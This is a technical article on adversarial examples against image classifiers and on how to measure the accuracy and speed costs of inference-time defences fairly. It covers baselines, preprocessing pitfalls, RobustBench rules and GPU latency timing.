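# Accuracy and speed costs of inference-time defences for image classifiers, and how to measure them fairly

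## Inference-time defences and their costs

An image classifier is a trained neural network that computes a score for each class on a fixed list and returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong class. An inference-time defence, which many papers call a test-time defence, tries to prevent this when the trained classifier is used, by changing either the input image or the computation that follows. This can cause mistakes on images that nobody has attacked, and it usually slows prediction down. Whether a defence is worth having depends on the added mistakes and delay as well as on the attacks it stops.

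### How small changes mislead a classifier

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes classifiers' vulnerability to small pixel changes to the way the effects of those changes add up. A simple classifier might multiply each pixel value by a weight, add up the products, and answer "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, none close to either end, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. The sum for this image is +0.5, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 (about 0.031) and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the sum by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96, to −0.46, and the answer becomes "dog".

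In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the change per value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.02 in this example. This is why a classifier can cope with noise that a defender adds but still fail on a much less visible pattern that an attacker chooses.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by ε in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the permitted range after each one.

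That permitted range is the perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), and it must be stated with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the ℓ∞ limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, the two image collections described below, and the ℓ2 limit at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, well above the 0.5 limit, so limits in different norms do not describe the same attack.

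Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, including its parameters, from black-box attackers, who do not. A query-based attacker is a black-box attacker who submits thousands of images and uses the model's outputs to work out how to alter an image. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that even a black-box attacker knows how the defence works. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction can be treated as secret, since the defender can always replace them.

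Some of the defences that least reduce accuracy and speed work against query-based attackers but not white-box ones. A query-based attacker compares the classifier's answers to two nearly identical images, and a little random noise is enough to spoil the comparison. A white-box attacker can compute gradients directly and average out the noise. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, therefore claim protection only against query-based attacks and say that noise as small as theirs does not stop white-box ones.

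### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most published measurements come from two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes. The version of ImageNet that researchers use for classification has 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and classifiers usually receive a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, an ImageNet crop contains 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

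A network that slides the same filters over every position of an image needs computation roughly in proportion to the number of positions. Classifiers for large images limit the increase by shrinking the image in their early layers. A generative model that cleans an image is less able to do this because it has to return a full-size image, often many times. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) timed one such defence, DiffPure, with batches of 32 images on one type of graphics processor (GPU) and recorded 12.39 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 81.54 seconds on ImageNet. The ratio of 6.6 reflects different generative networks as well as different image sizes, so it does not show how time scales with image size alone, but it is reason enough not to use a CIFAR-10 timing as an estimate for ImageNet.

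Random resizing and padding enlarges each image by a random amount before classification. It runs the classifier only once, but Byun and colleagues point out that the larger image makes that run slower.

### Four families of defence

The best first guide to how much computation a defence needs is what it does to a single image. A convenient unit is the network evaluation, or forward pass, which means running one image through one network once.

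**Perturbing the image once.** The defender makes one random change to the image and classifies the result. Byun and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation (sigma) of about 0.01 to the pixel values, which takes one extra line of code. The classifier still runs only once per image, so any drawback is a loss of accuracy.

**Averaging several perturbed copies.** The defender makes several altered copies of the image, runs each through the network, and merges the outputs or internal features into one answer. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift the image by up to d pixels in each direction, realign the resulting features and average them. This takes (2d + 1)² evaluations, counting the unshifted image, or 9, 25 and 49 for d = 1, 2 and 3. On CIFAR-10 they average just before the last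 layer, so every copy passes through nearly the whole network.

Some defences optimise the input or the network for each image, for instance by searching step by step for a nearby image that scores better on an auxiliary test. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Mao and colleagues that takes up to 40 gradient steps. Each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass (the computation of gradients through the network), so 40 steps and a final classification take about 81 passes, not counting any extra copies or helper networks. Other methods of this kind take a single step. The nine defences evaluated in the paper needed between 2 and 518 times the inference time of the same classifiers without the defence.

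**Purifying the image with a generative model.** The defender uses a generative model trained on natural images to redraw the input before classification. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images in many small steps. If the full noising process has 1,000 steps and the defender goes one tenth of the way, a noising time of 0.1, removing the noise takes about 100 evaluations of the network. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports timings consistent with this. DiffPure took 5.52 seconds per ImageNet image at a noising time of 0.05 and 17.07 seconds at 0.15.

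These categories overlap. The 2022 evaluation treats generative cleaning as a form of input optimisation, and some of its nine defences use it. It helps to separate the two when measuring compute, because an optimising defence often sends gradients back through the classifier, whereas a diffusion purifier mostly runs a separate network. That network may be far larger than the classifier, in which case counting network evaluations understates the compute used.

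### Accuracy, latency and throughput

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier gets right. The accuracy cost of a defence is how much the classifier's clean accuracy falls when the defence is switched on.

RobustBench defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within a set limit. Nobody can check every perturbation for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 8/255 and found a robust accuracy of 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. A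 robust accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the attack and the limit are stated.

RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop during prediction, because standard attacks often fail against them even when they are no more robust. A randomised defence may also classify the same image differently from one run to the next, so the definition of robustness has to change. The exclusion covers most of the defences described above, so their results are scattered across papers that use different attacks, base models and hardware.

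Measuring speed requires both latency and throughput. Latency is the time from receiving an input to returning its prediction, at a stated batch size (the number of images the hardware processes together). Throughput is the number of images classified per second when the hardware is kept busy. Throughput can be much higher than one divided by the single-image latency, because a GPU that processes one small image at a time leaves most of its capacity idle.

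Suppose a classifier takes 5 milliseconds to process one image and 8 milliseconds to process a batch of 25, on a GPU that can classify 4,000 images per second at full load. One defence averages the classifier's outputs over 25 copies of the image, run as one batch. Another purifies the image in 24 steps before classifying it, and each step takes as much time and computation as one run of the classifier. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

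| Set-up | Evaluations per image | Latency for one image | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 5 ms | 4,000 images/s |
| Average of 25 copies | 25 | 8 ms | 160 images/s |
| 24 purification steps, then classification | 25 | 125 ms | 160 images/s |

Averaging adds 60% to the latency and reduces throughput by 96%. This would matter little for a camera that checks one picture at a time, but a photo service with millions of uploads would need 25 times the hardware. Purification has the same throughput as averaging but keeps a single user waiting about sixteen times longer, because each step needs the previous step's output and the GPU cannot run them in parallel. A paper that reported only single-image latency could make averaging appear to need little extra computation.

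### Adversarial training, the usual alternative

The standard way to make a classifier robust is to train it to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the network parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that an attacker can cause with a permitted change δ to the image x with label y. In practice, the trainer alters each batch of training images to raise the current network's loss, then updates the network on the altered images. The resulting defence is static, meaning that neither the input nor the parameters change at inference, so the classifier runs as fast as any other of its size.

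Adversarial training slows training rather than inference. With T attack steps per batch, it needs T + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes where ordinary training needs one, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, which makes training take about eight times as much computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reported that few could use the method because it needed so much computation, and proposed a variant that needs less. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reported that even this variant took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, where ordinary training took minutes and hours respectively.

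Adversarial training can still take less computation overall than an inference-time defence, because its extra computation happens only once. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a hundred passes over them with seven attack steps per image add 35 million pairs of forward and backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, that equals 105 million forward passes. Averaging over 25 copies of each image adds 24 forward passes to every prediction. This exceeds the added training computation after about 4.4 million images, or between seven and eight hours at the 160 images per second in the table.

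The loss of clean accuracy is more lasting. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the exact matches alone give a similar average loss of 7.92 points. The ordinary accuracies come from papers and model libraries rather than from running all the models under the same conditions, and the newest robust model dates from 2024.

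The averages also cover many older and weaker models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard. The most robust ImageNet model has accuracies of 78.80% and 62.12%, at the smaller perturbation limit of 4/255.

A defender can also apply an inference-time defence to an adversarially trained network, but the accuracy losses then add up. When Lao and colleagues applied their averaging to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 85.02% to 84.93%. This 0.09-point drop excludes any accuracy the network had already lost through adversarial training.

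## Designing a like-for-like comparison

The drop of 0.09 points that Lao and colleagues measured is easy to interpret because they compared the same network with and without averaging. Comparing two different defences takes more planning. The evaluator has to choose, in this order, the attacker to resist, the checkpoint of the base model (the saved file of trained parameters), the preprocessing of the images, the settings of each defence, the hardware budget and the rule for judging the results. Earlier choices restrict later ones. For example, a base model that is good enough against query-based attackers may be useless against white-box ones. The evaluator should write down all six choices before the first measurement, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a choice that favours the defence they prefer.

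### The attacker

A threat model, as Carlini and colleagues use the term, describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer, which is harder to get. The threat model should also include the norm, the perturbation limit and whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access. For a query-based attacker, it should include the number of queries and whether each one returns the scores for all classes or only the winning label. For defences that process a batch of images jointly, Croce and colleagues, in their 2022 evaluation, also consider whether the attacker controls one image in the batch or all of them.

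Small differences in the limit are easy to miss. An early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, marks several CIFAR-10 entries that used a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255. Ordinary 8-bit image files store colour values in whole steps from 0 to 255, and 0.031 is about 7.9 of those steps. An attacker who has to save the altered image in such a file can therefore change a value by eight steps under the 8/255 limit but only seven under the 0.031 limit.

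Two defences may also be meant to resist different attackers. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count a successful ℓ∞ attack as breaking it, though they think the result is worth publishing. Byun and colleagues recommend their small random noise only against query-based attackers, so it should be compared with other defences under a query-based attack. A white-box result is also useful, but it does not refute their claim.

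### The base model as a control

Every inference-time defence needs its own base model as a control, with the same checkpoint run on the same images and the defence switched off. Croce and colleagues compared nine defences with their base models this way on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies of four of these defences, all at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, show how much the control matters.

| Defence by | Base model alone | With the defence | Change in points | Inference time |
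|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 | 8× |
| Wu and colleagues | 63.0% | 61.0% | −2.0 | 46× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 49.3% | 43.8% | −5.5 | 40× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 0.0% | 33.7% | +33.7 | 176× |

Of the four defences, only the one from Yoon and colleagues added any robustness, yet it ranks last by final robust accuracy. The defence from Alfarra and colleagues ranks first, but its base model was just as robust and eight times faster without it. The high scores come from how the base models were trained, and without controls a reader would credit them to the defences.

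The evaluator can separate the effect of the defence from the effect of training by running every defence on every base model. For example, three defences and two checkpoints, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, require six defended runs and two undefended controls. The evaluator can then also check whether a defence that helps an ordinary network harms a robust one. Swapping the base model is not possible when a defence relies on a helper network trained jointly with the classifier. In that case, the best control is a classifier of the same architecture, trained on the same data for the same time but without the helper.

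Differences in architecture can distort a comparison as much as differences in training. The CIFAR-10 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) include an ordinary ResNet-56 and a much wider, adversarially trained Wide ResNet-34-10. The difference between their clean accuracies doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the wider network would probably have been more accurate with ordinary training too. On ImageNet, Bunzel found an average accuracy loss of 8.52 points when he compared models with matching architectures, but 17.88 points when he used the best ordinary model as the reference. Evaluations of inference-time defences should avoid this ambiguity, because anyone who has the defended model can also run it undefended.

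The control must also be tested on the same images as the defence. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-evaluated RobustBench's ImageNet models on a sample of 1,000 validation images, whereas RobustBench's example ImageNet command uses 5,000. For eleven models, clean accuracy was 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher than the RobustBench figure, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.5 to 2.0 points higher. Since all eleven moved in the same direction, the smaller sample was probably easier. An evaluator who tested a defence on those 1,000 images but copied the base model's accuracy from the leaderboard could miss a loss of two points.

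### Preprocessing and the units of noise

Software usually divides the stored colour values by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, noise with a sigma of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 255 = 2.55 grey levels. Many classifiers then normalise the image by subtracting the training set's average from each colour value and dividing by the training set's standard deviation. The usual divisors for ImageNet are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue. Noise with a sigma of 0.01 added after this step therefore amounts to about 0.01 × 0.225 × 255 = 0.57 grey levels, a little under a quarter of its size on the 0–1 scale.

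| What "0.01" refers to | Standard deviation in grey levels |
|---|---|
| Sigma, pixels from 0 to 1 | 2.55 |
| Sigma, pixels from −1 to 1 (common in diffusion models) | 1.28 |
| Sigma, after CIFAR-10 normalisation | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| Sigma, after ImageNet normalisation | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| Variance, pixels from 0 to 1 | 25.5 |

The last row is included because some image-processing functions take the variance, which is the square of sigma, instead of sigma itself. If someone who wants a sigma of 0.01 enters 0.01 as the variance, the actual sigma is 0.1, and the noise is ten times as strong as intended.

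An evaluator who mistakenly adds the noise after normalisation will report too small a loss of accuracy. Applying the perturbation limit after normalisation makes the attack too weak, so the defence looks too robust. The simplest safeguard is to put the normalisation inside the model, as Croce and colleagues do in an example on the page for their RobustBench package. The model then accepts pixels from 0 to 1 and normalises them as its first step, so anything an attacker or defender adds to the input is in pixel units. The CIFAR-10 row of the table uses the divisors from that example (0.2471, 0.2435 and 0.2616).

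A common way to prepare ImageNet images is to shrink each one until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crop it to the central 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking partly removes any noise added beforehand. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones, for example, the standard deviation of independent noise falls by half. Unless a defence specifies otherwise, evaluators should add noise to the cropped image that the classifier receives and apply the attacker's limit to that same image.

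Even a redundant resizing step can change a ranking. In 2022 the RobustBench maintainers noticed that their code was resizing and cropping images from ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added blur, fog and other damage, although the images were already the right size. When they removed the step, the top two models changed places. The maintainers also warn that even clean accuracies on ImageNet can vary slightly with software versions, so the evaluator should record the versions and keep them the same for every run.

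Added noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1, and clipping moves them back to the nearest end of the range. At a completely black pixel, clipping removes all the negative noise and keeps the positive noise, which raises the pixel's average value by about 0.4 sigma, or one grey level at a sigma of 0.01. Clipping therefore makes dark images slightly brighter and bright images slightly darker. The effect is small, but two evaluators who use the same sigma are testing slightly different defences if only one of them clips.

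Saving the noisy image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value to the nearest whole grey level. At 2.55 levels of noise this hardly matters, since only about 16% of values return to their original level. At 0.57 levels about 62% do, and much of the defence is lost. Rounding also interferes with attacks that follow gradients through it. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so such an attack gets no useful information, even if the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

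### Settings and tuning

Most defences have settings such as the noise sigma, the number of copies or the number of purification steps. Batch size can also be a setting. For example, the defence by Mao and colleagues samples batches of extra images, and Croce and colleagues note that they ran it with batches of 50 instead of the original 512.

The images used to choose a defence's settings should not also be used for the final result. If an evaluator tries twenty values of sigma on the test images and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. With a downloaded checkpoint, dividing the test set is better than holding back training images for tuning. The checkpoint has usually trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and recognises them far more reliably than new ones, so using them would understate how much a defence reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test set could be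 divided, for instance, into 2,000 images for tuning and 8,000 for the final result. The 50,000 ImageNet "validation" images, which in practice serve as the test set, could be divided into 10,000 and 40,000. Each part should contain the classes in equal proportions, and the evaluator should publish the list of images in each.

Every defence must get the same amount of tuning. Developers know their own method well and have good reason to tune it until it works, but they often run rival methods with the default settings. The resulting gap reflects tuning effort as well as quality. A fair plan gives each defence the same number of trials on the same tuning images, with the same goal, such as the highest robust accuracy while losing at most one point of clean accuracy. Slow defences then use more GPU time, but giving every defence the same GPU time would leave slow ones with fewer trials. Equal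 trials are fairer for comparing how good each defence can be, but the evaluator should state which rule was used. If a defence has a single strength setting, such as sigma, it also helps to publish results for the whole range of values, because readers may prefer a different trade-off.

Researchers who copy results from other papers cannot control how those results were produced. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes an adversarial training method and compares it with nine earlier methods on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. It takes the earlier methods' results from their original papers or from another comparison. This saves a lot of computation, but readers cannot tell how thoroughly each of the nine methods was tuned.

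### The hardware budget and three baselines

The budget should specify the type of GPU, the numerical precision, the batch size and the maximum latency or minimum throughput. Croce and colleagues warn that the slowdowns they report depend on the classifier's architecture, the hardware and how well the code is optimised. A defence that takes 40 times as long as its base model on one system may take 25 or 60 times as long on another.

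With the budget fixed, a defence should be compared with three baselines. The undefended base model shows how much accuracy and speed the defence gives up. A current static robust model shows what can be achieved without extra computation at inference. A static model or ensemble with the same inference budget as the defence shows whether the extra computation would have helped more if used differently. Papers often leave out this last baseline, which is usually the hardest to beat.

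RobustBench is the obvious place to look for static models. Each has an identifier and can be downloaded with one line of code. In May 2026, the package page listed these among its entries, with their robust accuracy at the benchmark's ℓ∞ limits.

| Data set | RobustBench identifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | `Standard` (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
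| CIFAR-10 | `Wang2023Better_WRN-28-10` | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | `Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16` | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | `Bartoldson2024Adversarial_WRN-94-16` | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | `Bai2024MixedNUTS` | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| ImageNet | `Standard_R50` (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | `Singh2023Revisiting_ConvNeXt-T-ConvStem` | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| ImageNet | `Singh2023Revisiting_ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem` | 77.00% | 57.70% |
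| ImageNet | `Xu2024MIMIR_Swin-L` | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | `Bai2024MixedNUTS` | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The Bartoldson and Xu models have the highest robust accuracy listed for their respective data sets. On ImageNet, the Xu model also has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it uses Swin-L, a much larger and newer architecture, so this comparison doesn't show that a model can be made robust without losing clean accuracy.

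The package page lists the most robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in Bunzel's data at 73.10% and 58.92%, two to three points below the figures he gives. RobustBench lowers an entry when somebody submits a stronger attack, which may explain the gap, but it is safer to download the baseline and attack it again than to copy either number. The listing is also getting old. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, nobody had changed the project's code between 31 March 2025 and the index's check that August. Anyone claiming to beat the best static models should first search for newer ones.

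The two Wang models show why a defence needs a baseline with an equal compute budget. Their names give each network's depth in layers and its width. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width, so the 70-16 model needs about (70/28) × (16/10)² = 6.4 times the computation of the 28-10 model. Its clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher and its robust accuracy is 3.4 points higher. The defence of Alfarra and colleagues took eight times the inference time of its base model and gained no robustness. On ImageNet, moving from the smallest to the largest ConvNeXt model raises clean accuracy by 4.3 points and robust accuracy by 8.2. Larger models take longer to train, but a defender with enough compute for several network evaluations per image could run one of them instead.

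An evaluator can also compare the defence with an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Networks can be added until the ensemble uses as much compute as the defence. RobustBench accepts ensembles, including one of three ResNet-50s, and the MixedNUTS models in the table combine an accurate network with a robust one.

"The same budget" can mean equal latency or equal throughput, and these may call for very different baselines. In the invented timings from earlier, averaging over 25 copies cut throughput by a factor of 25 but raised latency only from 5 to 8 milliseconds. A static model with 25 times the computation would match the throughput, but it might well take longer than 8 milliseconds to classify an image. The evaluator should match whichever the application limits, or build a baseline for each.

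### Why RobustBench excludes most inference-time defences

RobustBench can rank its models because it attacks them all with AutoAttack and accepts only models on which that attack is likely to work. In their paper on the benchmark, Croce and colleagues ban randomness and optimisation loops, and require classifiers to have gradients that are generally not zero.

Randomness makes the gradients vary from run to run, which weakens attacks that follow them. Attackers can average the gradients over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation, but Croce and colleagues cite cases where this was not enough. To attack an optimisation loop end to end, the attacker has to compute gradients through every step, which can be very slow or numerically unstable, and successful attacks usually need a loss function written for each defence. Croce and colleagues considered a reliable ranking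 more important than a complete one. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if a dependable standard test appears.

The rules allow some methods that their inventors call test-time defences. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) changes only the last layer of a trained network. It computes the features that enter this layer for all training images and finds the independent directions u along which they vary, each with a variance λ. For a class with last-layer weights β, it gives each direction the score λ(β·u)², which is high when the features vary strongly along u and the class depends on that direction. It keeps the K highest-scoring directions for each class and removes the rest from the weights. The new weights replace the old ones once, before deployment, so the network has as many parameters as before and runs at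 the same speed. The method uses no randomness or loop, and the original checkpoint can serve as the control, but K still needs tuning.

RobustBench also lists a model by Kang and colleagues that solves a differential equation during prediction. Croce and colleagues counted the same method among their nine adaptive defences and found that it slightly weakened its base model. For most randomised or optimising defences, though, RobustBench can supply baselines but not a suitable test. AutoAttack with its usual settings is a weaker attack on these defences than on the leaderboard models, so the results would not be comparable.

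### Judging the results

With three or more measures, one option is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It then Pareto-dominates the other option, and anyone who cares only about these measures has no reason to choose the dominated one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. The following table uses invented figures. Defence A runs on the static robust model and defence B on the ordinary base model. The last two columns each combine clean and robust accuracy into a single score.

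| Option | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Latency | Mean of the two accuracies | Accuracy if 10% of images are adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 0% | 5 ms | 47.5% | 85.5% |
| Static robust model | 91% | 66% | 5 ms | 78.5% | 88.5% |
| Larger static robust model | 92% | 70% | 12 ms | 81.0% | 89.8% |
| Defence A | 90% | 68% | 20 ms | 79.0% | 87.8% |
| Defence B | 94% | 62% | 20 ms | 78.0% | 90.8% |

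The larger static model dominates defence A because it is more accurate, more robust and faster. Without a baseline that used a similar budget, the evaluator would have missed this. Compared only with its own base model, defence A looks like a reasonable trade, since it gains two points of robust accuracy, loses one point of clean accuracy and runs more slowly. None of the other four options dominates another. A difference counts as better or worse only if it exceeds the measurement error, so in practice some pairs will remain undecided.

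Any single score that averages clean and robust accuracy depends on an assumed share of adversarial images. *Robust Alignment* ranks its methods by the mean of clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is the accuracy a user would see if half of all images were adversarial. In the invented table, this mean puts the larger static model first and defence B fourth, behind even the dominated defence A. If the share of adversarial images is p, the expected accuracy is (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy. When p is 10%, defence B comes first, and it stays ahead of the larger static model as long as p is below 20%. If a mistake on an adversarial image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that threshold falls to about 2.4%. Adding latency to the score requires another weight, to convert milliseconds into points of accuracy.

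The same reversal occurs with real models. Of the CIFAR-10 entries above, the Bartoldson model has a higher mean accuracy than MixedNUTS, 83.7% against 82.5%. If only 10% of images are adversarial, MixedNUTS is more accurate, with 92.6% against 91.7%. Bunzel does not combine the two accuracies for a related reason, as he considers the trade-off two-dimensional.

If a decision needs a single winner, it is clearer to set limits in advance and then maximise one measure. Suppose the rule allows a loss of at most one point of clean accuracy and a latency of at most 20 milliseconds, and the highest robust accuracy wins. Defence B would then win in the invented table, but the larger static model would win if the rule allowed a loss of three points. The outcome still depends on a judgement about how much accuracy to give up, but the people who run the system can debate that judgement before anyone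 measures anything.

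## Timing a defended classifier

A latency limit such as 20 milliseconds is useful only if the evaluator times every defence in the same way. A simple timer in the code may measure only how long the main processor (CPU) takes to send instructions to the GPU, because the GPU carries them out separately. The best-known public rules for such timings are those of MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning behind them in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*. MLPerf compares hardware and software that run the same model, so some of its rules need changing when a defence has been added to the model.

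### Set where the clock starts and stops

For latency, the clock should start when the decoded image is in main memory and stop when the predicted label is back there. This interval covers the copy to the GPU, the defence, the classifier and the copy back. It leaves out reading and decoding the image file, which take equally long with and without the defence. It also leaves out one-time work before the first request, such as loading the network.

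MLPerf lets participants preprocess images before the clock starts because, according to Reddi and colleagues, no preprocessing is neutral between systems. A device with a built-in camera can deliver images in the ideal format, while a server that receives JPEG files from the internet cannot. An evaluator who borrows this rule must not count the defence as preprocessing. A diffusion purifier turns one image into another before classification, as resizing does. If it ran before the clock started, the defended classifier would seem as fast as its base model.

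MLPerf's rule for compressed data is a better precedent. In tests over a network, participants may compress the images to save transmission time, but decompression then counts towards the measured time, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference LoadGen python bindings*. The measured time for a defended classifier should likewise include any work done only because of the defence.

The timed interval should also include the classifier. Leaving out a 5-millisecond classifier halves the measured time for a one-step purifier that also takes 5 milliseconds, though it hardly matters for a purifier that takes 5 seconds.

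### Warm up

The first runs are slow because the software is still loading libraries, reserving memory and choosing routines. A benchmarking recipe for PyTorch, the software library in which researchers write most of these defences, shows how large the resulting error can be. It times two ways of doing the same calculation on a GPU and averages each over 100 runs. The times are in microseconds.

| How the timer was used | Multiply, then sum | Matrix product |
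|---|---|---|
| First 100 runs, without waiting for the GPU | 27.6 | 2,775.5 |
| Next 100 runs, without waiting for the GPU | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| After a warm-up, waiting for the GPU | 232.9 | 181.0 |

The matrix product is faster than the alternative, but it appears a hundred times slower in the first row. Nearly all of the difference comes from one call, which took about 0.28 seconds because it had to load a library.

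An example in PyTorch's *Performance Tuning Guide* uses five untimed warm-up runs for a compiled model. A defence may need more. Random resizing, for instance, produces images of many sizes, and the software may prepare new routines for each size. The warm-up should therefore include every image size, every batch size and, for a gated defence, both images that pass the preliminary test and images that fail it. It can end when the run times stop falling.

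### Wait for the GPU to finish

The CPU queues instructions for the GPU and moves on before they finish, so a clock read on the CPU can miss some of the GPU's work. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* recommends one of two remedies. The code can call `torch.cuda.synchronize()`, which waits until the queue is empty, before it reads the clock, or it can put markers called events into the queue, and the GPU records when it reaches each one. Events suit a single stage on the GPU. An ordinary clock is better for the full latency because it also includes work on the CPU. The code should synchronise before starting the clock as well as before stopping it, or unfinished work from the previous run will count towards the next.

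If the timer doesn't wait for the work to finish, the matrix product in the table seems to take 22.4 microseconds instead of 181.0, an eighth of the true time. The error can be much larger. In a sample report in NVIDIA's *Best Practices*, a batch of four images has a median latency of 1.97 milliseconds, but queueing the work takes only 0.004 milliseconds. The error also affects comparisons between methods. The matrix product takes 22% less time than the alternative when the timer waits, but seems to take only 11% less when it doesn't.

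Copying the predicted label back to main memory makes the code wait for the GPU to finish, so a full latency measurement is fairly safe. An evaluator who times only the defence and leaves its result on the GPU is more likely to stop the timer too early.

Some defences also make the CPU wait for the GPU. NVIDIA's *Writing Sync-Free Code* gives the example of a Python condition that checks whether a value on the GPU is above zero. The CPU cannot choose a branch until the GPU has produced the value. A gated defence usually has such a condition, so its latency should include the wait. Total latency should be measured without any extra synchronisation the evaluator adds to time each stage separately, because that synchronisation is not part of the defence.

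### Repeat, then report the median and a high percentile

Run times vary with the processor's clock speed and with whatever else the computer is doing. PyTorch's *Benchmark Utils* (2020) recommends repeating the measurement and taking the median, which is less affected than the mean by a few unusually slow runs. A high percentile shows how slow those runs are. NVIDIA timed a ResNet classifier on one A100 GPU, one image at a time. The average latency was 7.19 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 7.70, but the 99th percentile was 17.05, so about one request in a hundred took more than twice the average time.

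Reddi and colleagues calculate how many runs a percentile needs:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the percentile as a fraction, m is the permitted error in that fraction, and z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. Locating the 90th percentile to within 0.5 percentage points takes 23,886 runs, and locating the 99th to within 0.05 points takes 262,742. MLPerf requires only 1,024 runs when it tests one image at a time, so that phones can finish the test quickly. That many runs locate the 90th percentile to within about 2.4 points by the same formula.

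*DRIFT* recorded 5.52 seconds per image for DiffPure. At that speed, 1,024 runs take about 1.6 hours, and 262,742 would take nearly 17 days. A reasonable compromise is to report the 99th percentile of at least 1,000 runs for anything that takes less than a second, and the 90th percentile of 100 runs for slower defences. With 100 runs, the 99th percentile would depend on the one or two slowest.

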